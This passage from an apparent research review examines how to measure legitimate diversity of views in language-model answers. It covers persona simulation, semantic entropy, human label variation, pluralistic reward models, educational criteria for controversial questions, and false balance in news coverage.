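Much of this apparent gain in realistic diversity was random answering, which pulls any correlation towards zero. In a survey that people took twice, ten days apart, the Qwen personas with these remedies were only 33% to 59% as reliable as humans. When the researchers made the personas answer consistently, the improvement in the correlations disappeared.

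Bang and colleagues propose giving each persona fixed departures from its party's line on particular issues. On the same survey, this brought Qwen to 95% of human reliability, with a smaller error in the correlations than any other method with similar reliability. The departures are drawn at random, though, so the personas' opinions are stable but not determined by any respondent's answers. The method may be good enough for simulating a population, but it doesn't show what any real person thinks.

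Personas can also produce more between-person variation than the people they describe. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one European Social Survey participant, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with the participants' own. The attributes explained 19% of the variance in the real answers. They explained 2.4 times as much variance in one model's answers and 3.2 times as much in the other's.

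Real people with the same profile still differed a great deal, but rerunning a model with the same persona produced only 12% as much variation as the profile left unexplained among people. The synthetic answers also correlated only weakly (0.26 and 0.28) with those of the individuals they were based on. The models mostly exaggerated what a profile implies and omitted the individual differences it doesn't capture.

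In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona explained about 90% of the variance in how strongly models expressed it, and differences between repeated conversations explained about 7%. The experiment assigned the personas, so this result mainly shows that models follow such instructions consistently. Without knowing that, a reader could mistake the models for a population with firm and differing characters.

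The same thing could happen with a settled question. Suppose a researcher writes ten personas and tells three of them to distrust vaccines. If those three always claim that vaccines cause autism and the others never do, the total entropy is 0.611 nats, all of it between personas. The decomposition would classify this as pure disagreement, although the researcher wrote it into the prompts.

### Semantic entropy

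Researchers trying to detect false statements by language models treat varied answers as a warning sign. When a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, it often gives a different made-up answer each time it is asked. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) based a measure called semantic entropy on this observation. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of the measure.

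"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" sampled ten answers to each question and grouped answers that implied each other. Semantic entropy is the entropy across these groups, so rewording an answer doesn't increase it. The measure was meant to detect confabulations, the paper's term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib acts on sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a wrong one.

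Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Entropy based on exact wording had an AUROC of 0.69, and guessing would give 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues also tested having a system decline the questions with the highest semantic entropy, which improved accuracy on the remaining questions.

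Semantic entropy has nearly the same formula as some of the diversity metrics. Wright and colleagues grouped factual claims by the same two-way test and used the exponential of the entropy to measure the diversity of a model's knowledge. *HalluScan* (2026) divides semantic entropy by its maximum to get a hallucination score, while the study of multilingual prompting divided the entropy of agreement and disagreement by its maximum to get a diversity score. A model whose answers are split as evenly as possible would get the highest score for both hallucination and diversity.

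### How well the warning works

More recent tests are less favourable to semantic entropy. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. On question answering, semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66 for four small open models. Perplexity, a simpler measure of how improbable the answer's wording was under the model, scored 0.67 to 0.76 and needed only one answer. SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the model's internal states, scored 0.74 to 0.81. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from the 2024 study, which used different datasets and ten samples per question instead of five, but semantic entropy is no longer an obvious first choice.

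Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, the model was wrong in nearly half of the cases where all its samples agreed. Farquhar and colleagues had set out to detect only arbitrary errors, which don't include misconceptions learned in training.

Errors can also become consistent as a long answer goes on. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. The follow-on claims were nearly four times as common. Once a model has written a false statement, it continues as if the statement were true, and its uncertainty drops.

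The opposite mistake, a false alarm, is more relevant to diversity. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested for it with 539 sets of matched questions. In each set, one version had a single correct answer and another accepted any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." It scored 16 uncertainty measures on how well they picked out wrong answers, where 0 is random and 1 is a perfect ranking. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy fell from 0.589 on the single-answer questions to 0.429 on the others, and all the other measures fell too.

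A model that knows several valid answers and picks evenly among them has the same semantic entropy as one that guesses evenly among as many wrong answers. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes this problem as "conflating diversity with uncertainty" and adds that answers can differ without contradicting each other. For example, "in the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century", but semantic entropy puts them in separate groups because the second doesn't imply the first.

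*Why Don't You Know?* also included questions too vague to answer without clarification. Models rarely asked what the user meant. They settled on one reading and gave consistent answers, so their measured uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Entropy can therefore be low even when a question has more than one plausible reading.

### One number, two goals

An even split between the two factions is ideal when a model is asked to name one from the English Civil War, but an even split between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia means that half the answers are wrong. Rewarding entropy on both questions encourages guessing, and penalising it on both discourages legitimate variety.

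The conflict is sharper on questions of value. A filter that blocked high-entropy questions would stop a model from discussing car-free streets if its answers varied, but not if it always took the same side.

*Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) summarises how machine-learning researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in a model's knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question, for example because it is vague. Some methods separate the two by comparing several models, much as a survey compares several people. Researchers usually interpret disagreement between models as a sign that the models lack knowledge. Pluralism researchers can't assume the same about people, who may disagree because they want different things.

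### Errors and variation in human labels

Researchers who use human judgements as data usually ask several annotators to label each item. For decades, they treated any disagreement as error and kept the majority label. But annotators can have defensible reasons for labelling an item differently, and these differences are called human label variation.

The standard example is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite a case in which 100 annotators judged whether "advances in electronics come in waves" follows from "technological advances generally come in waves". Of the 100, 82 said it follows, 17 said neither and one saw a contradiction. The 17 have a reasonable case, since what is generally true of technology might not be true of electronics.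 The contradiction label looks like a mistake, but the count alone can't establish that.

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate disagreement from noise by asking annotators for reasons. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if no annotator who gave it still accepted their own explanation.

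| | Different labels per item | Agreement (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second round | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| After removing what annotators rejected in their own work | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Keeping only what most of the others accepted | 1.28 | 0.69 |

By this test, 129 of the 878 combinations of item and label were errors, or about 15%. In the remaining disagreements, people stood by their labels when they looked again. The second round is somewhat like asking Ana and Ben again, since a label that its author withdraws shows variation within a person. The rise in agreement is less informative, because removing labels that people reject tends to raise agreement.

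The result also depends on who validates the explanations. In one item, the text says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and annotators had to judge the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, then rejected that explanation in the second round. Two of the other three accepted it. The label is therefore an error under self-validation but legitimate under peer validation. The annotator was right to reject the explanation, because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a $5 maximum.

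A label's rarity was a weaker sign of error than other annotators' judgements of the explanations for it. The researchers ranked labels by how likely they were to be errors and scored each ranking by average precision. A random order scores 14.7%. Ranking by how few of 100 crowd workers had chosen a label scored 32.5%, while ranking by how many of the other three annotators' judgements supported its explanations scored 46.5%. GPT-4, which also saw the explanations, scored 31.3%. An evaluator who discards every unusual answer as noise would therefore lose many defensible ones.

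### Why people prefer different responses

Labels matter more directly when developers use them to train a model. In preference data, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one people like better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, counted the pairs where annotators disagreed about the better response, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. The remaining disagreements made up 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2.

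The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why people had disagreed. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, and the table shows the most common ones.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
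| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse for safety | 16% | 0% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and that treating it as noise is a mistake. Their error category consists largely of mistakes in the responses, such as false claims, that some annotators missed or considered less serious. Their figures are estimates because they inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the responses, and they agreed only moderately with one another about those causes. They also had no repeated judgements from the same annotators, so they couldn't tell how much of the disagreement came from individual annotators being inconsistent.

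Even if the estimates are right, they give limited support to pluralism about values, because much of the disagreement was about length and layout. A model could match that disagreement perfectly by producing long and short answers in the right proportions, even if its answers favored the same side on every political question.

Standard reward models didn't detect the disagreement. One trained on majority labels from MultiPref gave the response it scored higher an average 80% chance of winning when annotators were divided, and 79% when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. These identified divisive pairs better than chance, but far from perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and up to 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

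### Disagreement as something to preserve

Xu and colleagues go further and argue that human label variation is an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it embodies the plurality of human values. Researchers first discarded this variation as noise, then used it to make models more accurate. On this view, they should preserve it even when it doesn't improve accuracy. In practice, dataset builders would recruit annotators as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents, and would publish each person's labels. Where a system has to reach a single decision, it could record the dissent, as courts do when a minority of judges disagrees with a binding ruling.

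Their argument applies only to disagreement already known to be legitimate, because they define human label variation to exclude errors. They acknowledge in an appendix that reliably separating the two is still an unsolved problem. Publishing individual labels is a good idea either way, since it lets other researchers look for errors later. But their argument doesn't justify scoring a dataset or a model higher for raw disagreement, which can include errors such as misclicks.

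Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a training method that treats disagreement as information. They replace the single reward model with a small group of them, each with a weight. The group is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one response equals the share of people who prefer it. Its error is the average of

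(p̂ − p)²

where p is the share of people who prefer the first response and p̂ is the weight of the reward models that do. If 70% prefer the first response, a single reward model that always picks it has an error of 0.09. Two models with opposite preferences and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 have none. In tests on four datasets, groups of two to four reward models had lower errors than any single model that always picks a winner could achieve.

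A developer can then train a separate language model on each reward model and show users several answers, or draw one at random according to the weights. The method doesn't sort people into demographic groups, so it avoids assuming that everyone in a group thinks alike.

Calibrating a group of reward models to the percentage of annotators who prefer each response doesn't use annotators' identities, so it can't recover who holds which combination of preferences. Halpern and colleagues point out that infinitely many different populations can produce the same percentages. Two annotators with firm and opposite preferences split 50–50, and so, on average, do two who choose at random. Each reward model always ranks one response above the other, so the group can match 50% only by putting half the weight on each side. If the annotators were guessing, a perfectly calibrated group would represent their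 random choices as two firm, opposing positions.

In two of the four datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, length and format caused much of the disagreement. A third used scores from other models in place of human annotators. The reward models in each group ranked responses differently, but that doesn't show that they represent different values. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than matching the public's preferences.

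### Stable errors

Even when identified people answer the same questions repeatedly, the measured variation between them can include more than differences of opinion. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates an annotator's beliefs from their stable answering habits and from momentary noise. For example, someone who avoids the ends of a rating scale will differ from other people every time, whatever the question. Retesting removes the momentary noise but not this habit.

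Filtering out noise doesn't remove false beliefs that people hold firmly. If 30% of a population always says that vaccines cause autism and the rest always say they don't, all the entropy in the answers comes from differences between people. Those who believe the claim would endorse their own explanations a month later, so self-validation would classify their answers as legitimate variation. A pairwise-calibrated group of reward models would give 30% of its weight to models that prefer the false answer, if those people preferred it when comparing responses. These methods can establish that people mean what they say, but whether a stable disagreement is legitimate depends on the question.

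## Which questions are open to legitimate disagreement

Teachers also have to decide which questions are open to legitimate disagreement. They should set out the competing answers to an open question and stay neutral, but lead the class to the right answer when a question is closed. Philosophers of education have argued for about fifty years over how to tell the two apart. *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy* (Petrovic, 2016) describes three main criteria: behavioural, epistemic and political.

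### The behavioural criterion

Under the behavioural criterion, a question is open if many people disagree about it. Charles Bailey proposed this criterion in 1971, treating controversy as a "social fact" that can arise in any area of knowledge (Bertucio 2016, *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*). It is attractive because a teacher can use a survey to decide whether a question is open, without judging anyone's arguments.

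The standard objection is that if disagreement is enough to make a question controversial, then whether the Holocaust happened is controversial, because some people deny it. Petrovic asks how many people have to disagree, and whether their disagreement has to be reasonable. Requiring many people to disagree would exclude a small fringe, but it would still admit any falsehood that is popular enough. Bertucio cites a 2014 case in which a California school asked 13- and 14-year-olds to examine whether the Holocaust was real or a propaganda invention, and he notes that Bailey's criterion would permit the assignment.

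An evaluator who scores a model against an opinion survey is applying the behavioural criterion, whether or not she means to.

### The epistemic criterion

Robert Dearden proposed an alternative in 1981. On his epistemic criterion, a question is open if people can hold contrary views on it without those views being "contrary to reason". By reason he meant the public knowledge, critical standards and methods of checking that people have developed so far. Questions can therefore close over time. People could once reasonably disagree about what the far side of the moon was like, but on some points they no longer can.

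Michael Hand defended the criterion in 2008 from the premise that education should above all teach people to think and act rationally. He argued that if a teacher stays neutral wherever people disagree, her pupils will learn that consensus justifies a belief, when they should learn that evidence does. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, finds a second argument in Hand's work, against the opposite mistake of teaching one answer to a question the evidence doesn't settle. The evidence can't by itself bring a pupil to that answer, so a teacher who succeeds in imparting it must have used something other than reason, and that is indoctrination.

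Tillson rejects both arguments. On the first, he agrees with Warnick and Smith that pupils who get a mathematics problem without its solution conclude only that the teacher wants them to find it, not that no solution exists. On the second, he points out that a teacher can give reasons good enough to make a belief rational, even if other people can rationally reject it. His own, narrower defence of the criterion depends on the stakes. Everyone who might take up smoking needs to know that it causes cancer, so leaving pupils with a false belief about it would be immoral as well as bad teaching.

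Warnick and Smith's reply works less well for chatbots. A parent who asks about vaccines isn't doing an exercise, and will probably take a balanced answer to mean that scientists are undecided. Tillson's argument from the stakes applies directly to her case.

The most serious objection is Bertucio's. He argues that the epistemic criterion needs a shared body of public knowledge, which moral debate lacks because, as the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre held, people argue about morality from rival premises and have no common way to compare them. On this view, anyone who declares a moral question closed is only stating a preference, and in practice the majority of educators, or the loudest, will decide what counts as closed. The epistemic criterion would then reduce to the behavioural one. Dearden himself granted that serious people may disagree about whether a question is controversial. He asked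 whether a vote or a panel of experts could settle it, but gave no answer.

Hand applied his criterion in *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?* (2007), where he argued that moral objections to homosexual acts are rationally indefensible, so schools should affirm that such acts are morally legitimate. His *Moral education in the community of inquiry* sorts moral standards into justified, unjustified and controversial ones, and recommends neutrality only for the controversial ones. Sowey and Lockrobin reply in *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* that teachers' biases will often lead them to mistake a controversial standard for a settled one. In *Directing moral inquiry* (2020), Hand rejects the charge that this sorting demands too much of teachers, and he was still defending the criterion in *Revisited* (2026).

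Bertucio's objection is strong on questions such as abortion, but "collapse" is too strong a word, because the two criteria can give different answers. The behavioural criterion depends on how many people hold each view, while the epistemic one depends on methods of checking. If belief in a link between vaccines and autism rose from 30% of the public to 60%, the large studies would still have found no link. Bertucio allows that the epistemic criterion is comparatively unproblematic in science.

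### The political criterion

On the political criterion, a question is open if the public values of a liberal democracy don't entail an answer to it. The reasoning is that a state school acts for citizens who have no common religion or philosophy, so it should take sides only on grounds they share. *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* (Tillson, 2023) describes a related position, public reason liberalism, which requires both a policy and its justification to be acceptable to politically reasonable people.

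Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy favour a looser version, the "politically authentic" criterion. According to Bertucio, they want schools to prepare students for debates with real political consequences, even when some of the positions are irrational. Their criterion therefore has many of the same problems as the behavioural criterion.

Hand objects that schools which teach liberal values because the state holds them rely on coercion, however legitimate, and not on reasons. Bertucio adds that liberalism is itself one contested set of assumptions among several. A more basic difficulty for anyone building a metric is that the criterion makes sense only for questions of value and policy. A commitment to liberty and equality doesn't settle whether vaccines cause autism, so applying the criterion to facts would make almost every factual question open.

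### Rawls's burdens of judgment

The three criteria don't explain why intelligent, well-meaning people keep disagreeing. The philosopher John Rawls offered an explanation in *Political Liberalism* (1993), which he called the burdens of judgment. He listed six:

- The evidence is conflicting and complex.
- People who agree on which considerations are relevant may weigh them differently.
- Concepts are vague and have hard cases.
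- Each person's life experience shapes how they assess evidence and weigh values.
- There are often different kinds of moral consideration on both sides.
- No society has room for every value, so people have to choose between things worth having.

Rawls thought these burdens were permanent, so people who reason freely and in good faith will go on disagreeing about religion and morality. He concluded that reasonable citizens won't use state power to impose their entire outlook on others.

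An evaluator can check whether the burdens apply to a question. Residents who disagree about car-free streets weigh quiet against shop access differently, have different experiences of getting around, and want things that one street can't provide at once. None of this applies to the question of what Australia's capital is, and someone who answers "Sydney" is wrong.

But the list of burdens is so broad that people in almost any dispute could appeal to it. A person who distrusts vaccines can say that the evidence is complex and that her own experience has shaped how she reads it. Both statements may be true even though her belief is mistaken. The burdens explain how reasonable disagreement is possible, but they don't show that a particular disagreement is reasonable.

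Critics of Rawls also raise what is often called the asymmetry objection. If the burdens of judgment make people disagree about religion, they should make people disagree about justice too. People could then dispute the public values that the political criterion treats as common ground. Defenders answer that citizens who disagree about justice at least share some basic commitments, such as freedom and equality, and argue about what these require.

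### Seven questions

There are two harder cases besides the five test questions. One is whether slavery is wrong, a moral question on which almost everyone now agrees. The other is the cause of peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine, because dissenters overturned the consensus on it. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused most of these ulcers. They were right, and they won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

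| Question | Behavioural | Epistemic | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Closed, unless enough people say Sydney | Closed | Doesn't apply |
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Open | Closed | Doesn't apply |
| Should the city close more streets to cars? | Open | Open | Open |
| To which state does Western Sahara belong? | Open | Partly open | Probably open |
| Are there infinitely many primes? | Closed | Closed | Doesn't apply |
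| Is slavery wrong? | Closed today | Closed today | Closed today |
| Do bacteria cause most ulcers? (asked in 1984) | Closed | Open | Doesn't apply |

In the Western Sahara dispute, who controls the territory and who claims it are matters of record, but how to judge the competing claims to sovereignty remains open.

All three criteria are about contrary views, so the question about primes is closed even though it has several proofs. Sowey and Lockrobin make a similar point about morality. People who agree that lying is wrong may believe it because lying erodes trust, because it uses the listener as a means, or because it corrupts the liar. A model could likewise give several reasons why slavery is wrong without casting doubt on that conclusion. A diversity metric that rewarded such variety in reasons would reward something useful.

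Whether slavery is wrong is a closed question today, but some of these criteria could have left it open in the past. In a slave-owning society around 1800, many people defended slavery, so the behavioural criterion would have made the question open. Under the political criterion, the result would have depended on whether that society's public values extended to the people it enslaved. Dearden's epistemic criterion has a similar problem, because he tied reason to the standards of the time. Bertucio objects that this leaves no way to say that one age's prevailing moral reasoning was worse than another's. Defenders of the epistemic criterion can reply that the arguments against slavery were already better in 1800, whatever most people thought. This is the better view, but it means dropping the standards of the time from Dearden's definition.

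A model can treat the wrongness of slavery as settled and still explain the arguments that people once gave for it. Widmer (2026), in *Addressing controversial ideas in philosophy class*, discusses how to teach texts such as Aristotle's defence of natural slavery and argues that students' moral discomfort is a good starting point for criticism.

The behavioural criterion leads to the opposite mistake with ulcers. Their cause would have counted as settled because few people doubted the usual answer. Under the epistemic criterion, the question was correctly open. Marshall and Warren had found the bacterium in biopsies from almost all of their ulcer patients, so their view was not contrary to reason, even though most specialists rejected it.

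Few evaluators can assess biopsies, though, so most will rely on expert agreement instead. A book reviewed in Education Next's *On Teaching Controversy* does this. It separates topics that divide the public but not experts, such as evolution and global warming, from topics that divide both, and advises teachers not to be neutral about the first kind. Expert agreement gives the right result on vaccines but would have given the wrong one on ulcers in 1984. That risk is probably acceptable for a metric if someone keeps the list of closed questions up to date, since the alternative is to credit every challenge to a consensus, including the many that fail. But a metric shouldn't penalise a model for describing a minority hypothesis and the evidence for it.

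These cases also suggest a fix to the definition of a reasonable answer that Sorensen and colleagues use, which requires either suggestive evidence or substantial agreement. The definition could count agreement only when the evidence has not already ruled the answer out. It would still accept all the positions on car-free streets and the bacterial theory of ulcers, but it would reject the belief that vaccines cause autism, however many people held it.

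### Manufactured scientific controversy

People sometimes create the appearance of disagreement on purpose. *Controversy Over Uncertainty* (Ceccarelli, 2010) reviews cases that scholars of rhetoric have called manufactured scientific controversies. In each case, experts largely agree, but someone tries to delay or promote a policy by telling the public that there is an ongoing scientific debate.

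The best-known evidence of such a plan is a 1969 memo from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, which calls doubt "our product" and a means of establishing a controversy. Scholars usually rely on leaked documents like this one to prove a political motive, and less often point to inconsistency. For example, before Thabo Mbeki became president of South Africa, he argued that AIDS patients should get even unproven drugs, but as president he refused to distribute HIV drugs, citing a controversy over whether HIV causes AIDS.

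Ceccarelli distinguishes two types of manufactured controversy. An "epistemological filibuster" delays a policy, as when opponents of carbon limits insist that climate science is unsettled. A "fairplay wedge" promotes a new one, as when advocates of intelligent design ask schools to teach both sides of a supposed scientific debate about evolution. Both exploit the expectation in journalism, law, politics and education that each side should get a hearing. Scientists look dogmatic if they refuse to debate, but agreeing makes the two sides seem comparable. The campaigners also present peer review as a way of silencing heretics, which makes it harder to use against them.

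Honest dissent can look similar from outside, since Marshall and Warren also opposed a consensus. But they published their evidence in a medical journal to persuade other specialists, while a manufactured controversy is aimed mainly at the public and can succeed without persuading any experts. These signs identify campaigns better than individuals, because a sincere contrarian can support a campaign whose organisers are insincere. A bad motive also doesn't make a claim false. The evidence on smoking shows that the tobacco companies were wrong, and the memo only helps explain why they kept arguing.

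Harker (2015), in *Creating Scientific Controversies*, defines a created controversy as one in which experts broadly agree but the public perceives deep scientific uncertainty. His cases include the anti-vaccine movement. This definition suits AI outputs better than one that requires a motive, because a developer who rewards variety may have no wish to mislead anyone about vaccines but could still have the same effect on readers as someone who does.

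The cause of a model's dissent is easier to investigate than a company's motives. An evaluator can ask the same question with and without the instruction to be diverse, or compare the model before and after training on a diversity reward. If the dissent appears only with the instruction or the reward, that is what caused it. The evaluator still has to check the evidence and the values at stake, because a request for variety can bring out a legitimate view the model had been leaving out.

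### The case for disagreement about facts

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that disagreement can be legitimate on questions of fact as well as questions of value. They focus on the people who build and test AI systems, such as annotators, evaluators and the members of the public whom developers consult about rules. When developers exclude or water down relevant disagreement among these people, Fazelpour and Fleisher call the result perspectival homogenization. It is a fault in how developers build a single system, so it can occur even if that system's outputs differ greatly from those of its competitors.

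They give four reasons why disagreement can help people find the truth.

A varied group has more information and more ways to solve a problem, so its members are less likely to make the same mistakes. People who expect others to see things differently also prepare more carefully and share more of what they know. Members of homogeneous groups tend to overestimate how much they have in common and keep their doubts to themselves. The benefit of variety is largest for complex or uncertain tasks and may be negligible for routine ones.

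**Some people are better placed to know.** This reason comes from standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy. The theory holds that what people can know depends partly on their social situation, and that members of a marginalised group can develop concepts and habits of attention that others lack. For example, they are more likely to recognise a coded insult. They have to achieve this advantage by examining and resisting their situation together, so recruiting annotators by demographic category alone doesn't guarantee it.

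**Arguing produces evidence.** Both the person who makes a claim and the person who denies it have to give reasons. Each side looks for support for its own position and flaws in the other's, so even people's usual bias towards their own views helps the group. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite research in which groups that disagreed were better at solving a logic puzzle. Continued disagreement also keeps a minority hypothesis under consideration long enough to test it.

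**Disagreement is evidence about how confident to be.** A well-informed colleague's disagreement is a reason to be less sure, even before hearing her argument. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence because it is about how reliable one's judgement is, not about the subject. If annotators disagreed about many of the labels in a dataset, users should be less confident in a system trained on it. If people reached the same conclusion in different ways, that conclusion deserves more confidence.

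One of their examples shows how treating disagreement as noise can silence the person who knows most. Several evaluators check a model's output for privacy risks. One of them flags a risk that the others miss, because she knows about other datasets that someone could combine with the output to identify people. Whether that risk exists is a factual question, and she is right, but a majority vote records the output as safe and treats her as an outlier.

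The argument is persuasive for complex tasks, but Fazelpour and Fleisher say not every minority position is worth preserving. They also say most of the benefits come from people responding to one another, so collecting fifty isolated judgements and averaging them, as many annotation projects do, loses much of the value. Asking for written justifications recovers some of it.

When competing views are equally justified, they also suggest that a system present them in a balanced way, for which entropy is a suitable measure. When there is a justified consensus, they prefer a proportional presentation, because balance would "unjustifiably amplify outlier views". That rules out using entropy on the vaccine question, but leaves open what the presentation should be proportional to. In the running example, the false answer would get 30% of the space if the presentation were proportional to public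 opinion and almost none if it were proportional to expert opinion, so only expert opinion avoids amplifying the outlier view.

### Does the argument cover dissent from a model?

Fazelpour and Fleisher defend disagreement among people who hold their views for reasons. Some of their four arguments apply better than others to a model that produces dissent on request, though a developer might try to use them all to defend one.

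A model sampled many times draws on the same training, so disagreement among its answers doesn't add knowledge the way a new colleague would. It may still bring out something that the model's usual answer omits. For example, a model told to look for objections might mention the privacy risk that most of the evaluators missed, which is useful because a person can check the risk and confirm it. Disagreement between models with different training data could add more, although the similarity of their answers suggests that they also share many blind spots.

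Standpoint theory gives almost no support to model-generated dissent. Telling a model to answer as a member of a marginalised group treats a demographic label as a source of insight, which is the mistake Fazelpour and Fleisher warn against. Models given such labels also tend to exaggerate what the labels imply.

The benefits of argument may carry over better to manufactured disagreement, since an objection that nobody holds can still prompt a reader to look for evidence. A human opponent, however, also looks for new evidence and notices when a reply is weak. Experiments on groups could test whether staged dissent works as well as real dissent.

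The fourth reason counts against generated dissent. A colleague's disagreement is evidence because she would probably have agreed if the case had looked strong to her. A model rewarded for disagreeing will disagree however strong the case is, so its dissent is no reason to be less confident. Readers who don't know about the reward may lose confidence anyway. On the vaccine question, they would become less sure of something the evidence supports, which is also what the organisers of a manufactured controversy want.

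Labelling would prevent some of this harm. A heading such as "possible objections to check" doesn't imply that any expert holds them. A diversity metric that scores only the content would give the same credit to labelled objections and to false claims presented as fact.

### Factual questions with a real dispute

Models can also fail by leaving out a real dispute. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu argue that factual questions can have several legitimate answers, depending on whose sources and authorities one recognises. They collected 1,139 disputed factual claims from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, and tested whether four language models acknowledged the dispute. None did so reliably, and having the models reason before answering hurt more than it helped.

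The Western Sahara question is of this kind. An evaluator who treated every factual question as having one correct answer could give full marks to a one-word response and penalise a better response for naming two claimants. The benchmark is therefore good evidence against the simple rule that factual questions should get one answer and questions about values should get many.

Its list of disputes needs the same scrutiny as any other reference set. A claim may be disputed because two authorities of comparable standing disagree, or because one party rejects good evidence. A benchmark that gave the same credit for acknowledging either kind of dispute would be applying the behavioural criterion to facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) has a similar problem with sources instead of people. Its benchmark has 1,094 questions on which web documents conflict, and it tests whether models can recall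 both accounts without seeing the documents. Each account has independent support, but one may still be a mistake that several websites repeat.

Good answers about Western Sahara and vaccines can both mention a disagreement, but only the answer about Western Sahara should leave the question open. A metric therefore has to account for a response's conclusion as well as the number of positions it mentions.

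## Presenting settled questions as open

Journalists had this problem before AI developers did. Reporters are expected to be fair to both sides of a dispute, which in politics usually means giving each side about the same space. Doing the same on a settled question produces false balance, because readers come away thinking the opposing positions have comparable support.

### Balance in news coverage

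In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) measured how often this happened in American coverage of global warming. They sampled 636 news stories from 1988 to 2002 in four leading newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. Of these, 340 discussed whether humans were contributing to the warming. The researchers sorted those stories by how they treated the view that natural fluctuations explained all of it, and compared the result with the reports of the United Nations climate panel.

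The table gives their results, with an effective number of views added to show how each kind of story would score on entropy. A story that emphasises one side is assumed to give that side 80% of the space.

| Treatment of the human contribution | Share of stories | Effective number of views |
|---|---|---|
| Only the case that it exists | 6% | 1 |
| Both sides, with emphasis on the case that it exists | 35% | 1.65 |
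| Both sides, with roughly equal attention | 53% | 2 |
| Both sides, with emphasis on doubt | 6% | 1.65 |

Boykoff and Boykoff judged that the stories closest to what scientists were saying gave both views on whether humans contribute to global warming but emphasized that they do. Entropy is highest for stories that give the two views equal weight, and it doesn't distinguish stories that emphasize the human contribution from stories that emphasize doubt about it. The difference between the newspapers and the scientific reports was statistically significant in every year from 1990 on.

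The paper cites a remark by two media researchers, Sharon Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters, that balance is often "a surrogate for validity checks". A reporter without the time or training to find out which scientist is right can at least quote both. An evaluator who counts the viewpoints in a response without checking any of them does much the same thing.

The media may still present settled questions as open. According to *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review of the evidence on the painkiller and autism, news reports in September 2025 created false balance by treating the US president's warnings about the drug and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

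### What readers conclude

Counting stories can't establish how readers interpreted them. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested readers' perceptions. He told every participant exactly how the experts were divided, which should have made it easy to avoid misjudging the consensus.

In the main experiment, 393 people each read one statement about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel was nearly unanimous on two of the four statements. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. The panel was divided on the other two. For example, 38% agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed.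 Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read a short comment from one economist on each side and knew how Koehler had chosen the comments.

Participants then estimated how much the experts agreed. In one question, they estimated the probability that two randomly chosen panel members would share an opinion. For the carbon tax, the percentages imply about 87% regardless of what any single economist wrote, so the comments should have made no difference. They made little difference on the divided statements. But on the near-unanimous ones, people who had read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy.

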